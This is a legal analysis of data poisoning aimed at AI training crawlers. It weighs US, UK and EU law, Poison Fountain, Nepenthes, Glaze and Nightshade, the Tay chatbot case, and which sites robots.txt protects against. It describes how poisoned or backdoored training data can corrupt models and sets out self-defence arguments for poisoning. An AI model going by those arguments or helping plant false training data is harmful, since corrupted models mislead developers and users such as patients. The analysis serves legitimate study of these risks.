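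## Whether serving poisoned data is lawful

Developers may have a duty to take some care with their training data, but the people who corrupt it may also be breaking the law. No court appears to have ruled on whether a site owner may serve false material to a crawler. Publishing nonsense on one's own website is generally legal, but it is less clear whether it remains so when the owner hopes a model will learn from it.

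Scholars have mostly approached the question through laws against hacking. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) warned in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* that it was unclear whether hacking now included tricking a machine as well as breaking into it.

### Computer damage in US law

Most offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) require someone to access a computer without permission, and a site owner who answers a crawler's request doesn't access the developer's computer. Section 1030(a)(5)(A), as published in govinfo's *Title 18 § 1030*, doesn't require access. It makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation to a protected computer. Courts treat almost any computer on the internet as protected. Under the Act, damage includes anything that corrupts data or software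 or makes it harder to use.

A poisoned model seems to fit that definition. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) concluded that poisoning probably violates the provision. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users and began posting racist comments within a day because trolls had fed it such material. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) had said only that poisoning "could plausibly" be a violation. They asked when innocuous inputs become malicious, and at what point a system that learns from the public counts as damaged.

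Tay's users sent their messages to Microsoft, but a developer's crawler fetches web pages. The site owner could argue that the developer caused the transmission by requesting the page and then chose to train on it. A prosecutor could reply that the owner set up the server to send crawlers false text, and that requesting a page is not consent to sabotage.

The owner could argue, by loose analogy to the recent decision in Amazon v. Perplexity, that the crawler's operator did the relevant act. The court held that when an AI agent helps someone use a website, the user accesses the site, not the agent. Ropes & Gray's *Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that liability may depend on which machine communicates with the site's server. But the decision concerned access, while section 1030(a)(5)(A) depends on who caused the transmission and the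 damage.

Intent separates the tools more clearly. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth serves true but irrelevant facts, so it would be hard to show that its users mean to damage a model. A tarpit uses up a crawler's time, but the crawler can leave. The victim of a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a computer with traffic, can't, and prosecutors have used this provision against such attacks. An owner who installs Poison Fountain because it might corrupt a model is in a weaker position.

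Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain has changed any model, but this would not be a complete defence because the CFAA also punishes attempts. The maximum sentence for a first offence is usually one year, but it rises to ten if the act causes certain harms, or would have caused them had it succeeded. These include interference with medical care and losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of investigating counts as a loss, so a developer whose engineers cost $100 an hour would reach $5,000 after 50 hours of looking for poisoned data.

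The developer could also sue for compensation. It would have to show that its crawler took the pages and that the pages caused damage or loss, and it might have to reveal that it had ignored the site's robots.txt. That may be one reason no such case has appeared.

### The British offence

Section 3 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is wider in some ways. It covers anyone who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, and who intends to impair the computer's operation or the reliability of its data, or is reckless about doing so. Prosecutors don't have to prove damage. The offender need not have a particular computer in mind, so an owner who serves poisoned data to any crawler that visits could still be guilty. The maximum sentence is ten years.

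The prosecution's main difficulty would be the word "unauthorised", since the site owner controls the server and the developer's crawler requested the page. In DPP v Lennon (2006), a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that the company's general consent to receive email didn't extend to messages sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue that requesting a page likewise isn't consent to receive data meant to disrupt the developer's system. The comparison is weaker if the site's robots.txt disallowed the crawler, because the company in Lennon had no such warning and did nothing to fetch the emails.

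Recklessness could matter for people who pass on poisoned data they haven't read. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, the documentation for a plugin that adds the feed to Discourse forums, warns forum owners that they are trusting the feed's content and forwarding it. An owner who ignores that warning may not intend any particular harm but could struggle to deny knowing the risk.

### People harmed by a poisoned model

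Suppose a hospital's chatbot learns a false dose from a poisoned page and a patient is hurt. The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator, and physical injury is one of the harms that permits a claim. The patient would first have to prove the violation and then trace the false dose to one page among billions, which current attribution methods do poorly. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warns that even prosecutors might struggle to use the CFAA when an attack on a model injures bystanders.

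The patient could more easily identify the hospital and the developer, but might still struggle to win a case against them. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues noted that courts had generally not held software vendors liable under product liability law when someone attacked their software. Courts also had no industry standard for judging whether a developer had been negligent. The European standards now being prepared could eventually provide one.

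Calo and colleagues argue that failing to anticipate that a system could be tricked is as irresponsible as having inadequate security. This is convincing when a developer trains on a site publicly known to serve poisoned data, but much less so when no reasonable check would have found the errors.

### The self-defence argument

Defenders of poisoning point out that site owners have few other ways to stop scraping. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) lists copyright, contract and the CFAA among an owner's possible claims, but some of these are weak against scraping of public pages. According to *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that the CFAA did not apply when the company hiQ scraped LinkedIn against LinkedIn's wishes, though the court said other remedies might exist. One of these is trespass to chattels, a claim for interference with someone's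 property. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that in California this claim requires injury to the computer itself, which ordinary scraping rarely causes.

Bick (2024) describes AI poisoning as self-help, the legal term for protecting one's rights without going to court. Thomson goes further and suggests that data poisoning may be an answer to "an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights of artists and users". Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) accepts that poisoning may be illegal but raises the possibility that it is justified if the state approves of practices that cause serious injustice. But civil disobedience is usually open, and although Poison Fountain announces its purpose, it works only if developers fail to notice the errors in its text.

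Self-defence normally permits only necessary force, and only against the attacker. Serving false text can go beyond what is necessary and harm people other than the scraper. If a model learns an error from the text, the people who rely on its answers suffer. The rabies hoax similarly misled DuckDuckGo's users, though through search rather than training.

A trap can also catch the wrong crawler. *The Great Scrape* points out that scraping makes the web searchable and serves "countless researchers and journalists". Site owners often decide whom to trap by the name a crawler gives. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes that name as self-reported, so a scraper can avoid the trap by using another one. Poisoning can also harm developers who have the creators' consent, because cloaked images may end up in their models, as Allard School of Law's *Protective Poison* warns.

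Owners have less harmful options than poisoning. According to Cloudflare's explanation in Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025), blocking can backfire because it alerts the crawler's operator. AI Labyrinth shows, however, that a decoy needn't contain falsehoods. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* describes using altered content to identify scrapers that hide their names, and an owner could then take that evidence to a lawyer. The self-defence argument is therefore much stronger for wasting a crawler's time than for teaching a model false medical advice.

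### An artist's cloak and Poison Fountain

An artist who uses Glaze publishes their own picture, with an accurate caption, and gives everyone the same file. If a developer trains on it, the main result is a model that imitates the artist badly. It would be difficult to call this damage to a computer system.

Nightshade is closer to being unlawful, because it can change what a model draws for every user who asks for a dog. Shan and colleagues describe it as a reason for developers to respect opt-outs. They imagine Disney cloaking its pictures of Cinderella while coordinating with other companies on how to poison the concept "mermaid". Coordination would make the deterrent stronger, but it would also look more like a plan to alter a shared model. Wanting developers to respect opt-outs doesn't cancel an intention to cause damage. The artist can better argue that the damage happens only if a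 developer trains on a picture that its owner had refused to supply.

Poison Fountain's users can't rely on that argument as easily. According to Futurism, the project's website says that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that the project wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A prosecutor could cite this as strong evidence of intent. The aim also goes beyond self-defence, since a developer that paid every author and obeyed every robots.txt would still be a target. A site owner who uses the feed only to keep crawlers away may not share this aim, but would have to explain why they chose a tool with that stated purpose.

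### Copyright opt-outs in the EU

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which includes much AI training, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 3 allows research organisations to mine works for scientific research even if the rights holder objects.

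Robots.txt is the most common tool for such a reservation. Cloudflare adds text to its customers' files stating that any restriction in its content signals is a reservation under Article 4, according to a forum member who quotes the text in a discussion of the Discourse plugin. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

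The voluntary Code of Practice makes the duty more specific. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable signals. They also commit not to bypass effective technological protections, such as paywalls. These commitments cover crawlers that a company runs or has others run for it. They less clearly cover datasets that somebody else had already scraped.

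The AI Downside's *Is It Legal for AI to Train on Your Data?* (2026) objects that ordinary people can't realistically use the opt-out. An illustrator who posts on a social network, for example, can't edit the network's robots.txt. A cloak does stay with the picture, and *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), written in Glaze's defence, argues that applying one probably counts as an explicit opt-out. This is doubtful under EU law, because a cloak is meant to go unnoticed and states no preference. An artist would be safer attaching a signed refusal as well.

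### Whether removing a cloak is circumvention

US law distinguishes controls on access from controls on use. Section 1201(a) of the Copyright Act bans bypassing a measure that controls access to a work, such as a password. Section 1201(b) covers measures that protect the owner's other rights, such as copy protection, but bans only making or supplying tools to defeat them. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* suggests that Glaze may control access, though it calls the law's application an open question. That suggestion seems weak, since anyone can open and view a cloaked picture. If a cloak instead controls use, a developer could probably remove it from its own copies without breaking section 1201, but distributing a tool made specifically for removing cloaks would be riskier.

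Even a valid access claim may depend on where the artist sues. In *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims* (2026), Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues report that the Ninth Circuit allows access claims on their own but the Federal Circuit does not. Recent suits over AI training concern logins, paywalls, rate limits and CAPTCHAs, all of which restrict access more directly than a cloak. In *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (2026), Authors Alliance opposes giving robots.txt the same legal force, because site owners could then forbid uses that copyright law permits.

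An artist has a better argument in the EU. Article 6 of the 2001 copyright directive requires member states to prohibit the act of circumvention itself. The article protects technology designed to prevent or restrict uses the rights holder has not authorised, and its examples include encryption and any "other transformation of the work". A cloak transforms the picture and is meant to restrict training.

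The measure must also be "effective", meaning it achieves its protective purpose. A developer would argue that a cloak does not prevent copying and that ordinary image editors can remove it. The artist could answer that people break encryption too, and that the law would be pointless if it protected only unbreakable measures. No court appears to have settled whether cloaks are effective in this sense. Until one does, a developer that detects a cloak is legally safer discarding the picture than removing the cloak.

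### Whether obeying robots.txt avoids the poison

People who serve poisoned data sometimes say that it harms only crawlers that break the rules, but that depends on how each site is set up.

| Material | What robots.txt tells crawlers | Would an obedient crawler avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse plugin with default settings | Stay out of the poisoned pages | Yes |
| Nepenthes site in 2026 | Stay out of the download folders only | No |
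| Poison Fountain's own feed | Nothing usable, because the request returns generated text | No |
| False comment on a blog that welcomes crawlers | Crawling is allowed | No |

The plugin supports the claim because it hides the links from human visitors and lists the poisoned pages as off limits to crawlers, although a forum's owner can switch that listing off. An owner who leaves it on also has a better self-defence argument, because any crawler that collects the poison has ignored a clear refusal.

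The other cases contradict it. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, but Zhang and colleagues found that it collected pages from both the Nepenthes maze and the Poison Fountain feed. The tools' developers run those two sites, but other websites that pass on the feed have their own robots.txt files, and many may ban crawlers properly.

A developer could avoid sites like the feed by treating a robots.txt file as a refusal if it contains text but no valid rules. The developer would lose some honest sites with broken files, and would still collect any poisoned data that sites invite crawlers to take.

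Respecting opt-outs therefore protects training data mainly against owners who object to crawling and say so. It offers no protection against people who want crawlers to collect their material, such as propagandists, buyers of expired domains and strangers who plant comments on other people's pages. They also have the most reason to plant a particular belief or a backdoor. Another drawback of obeying every refusal is that it removes many careful news outlets from the data.
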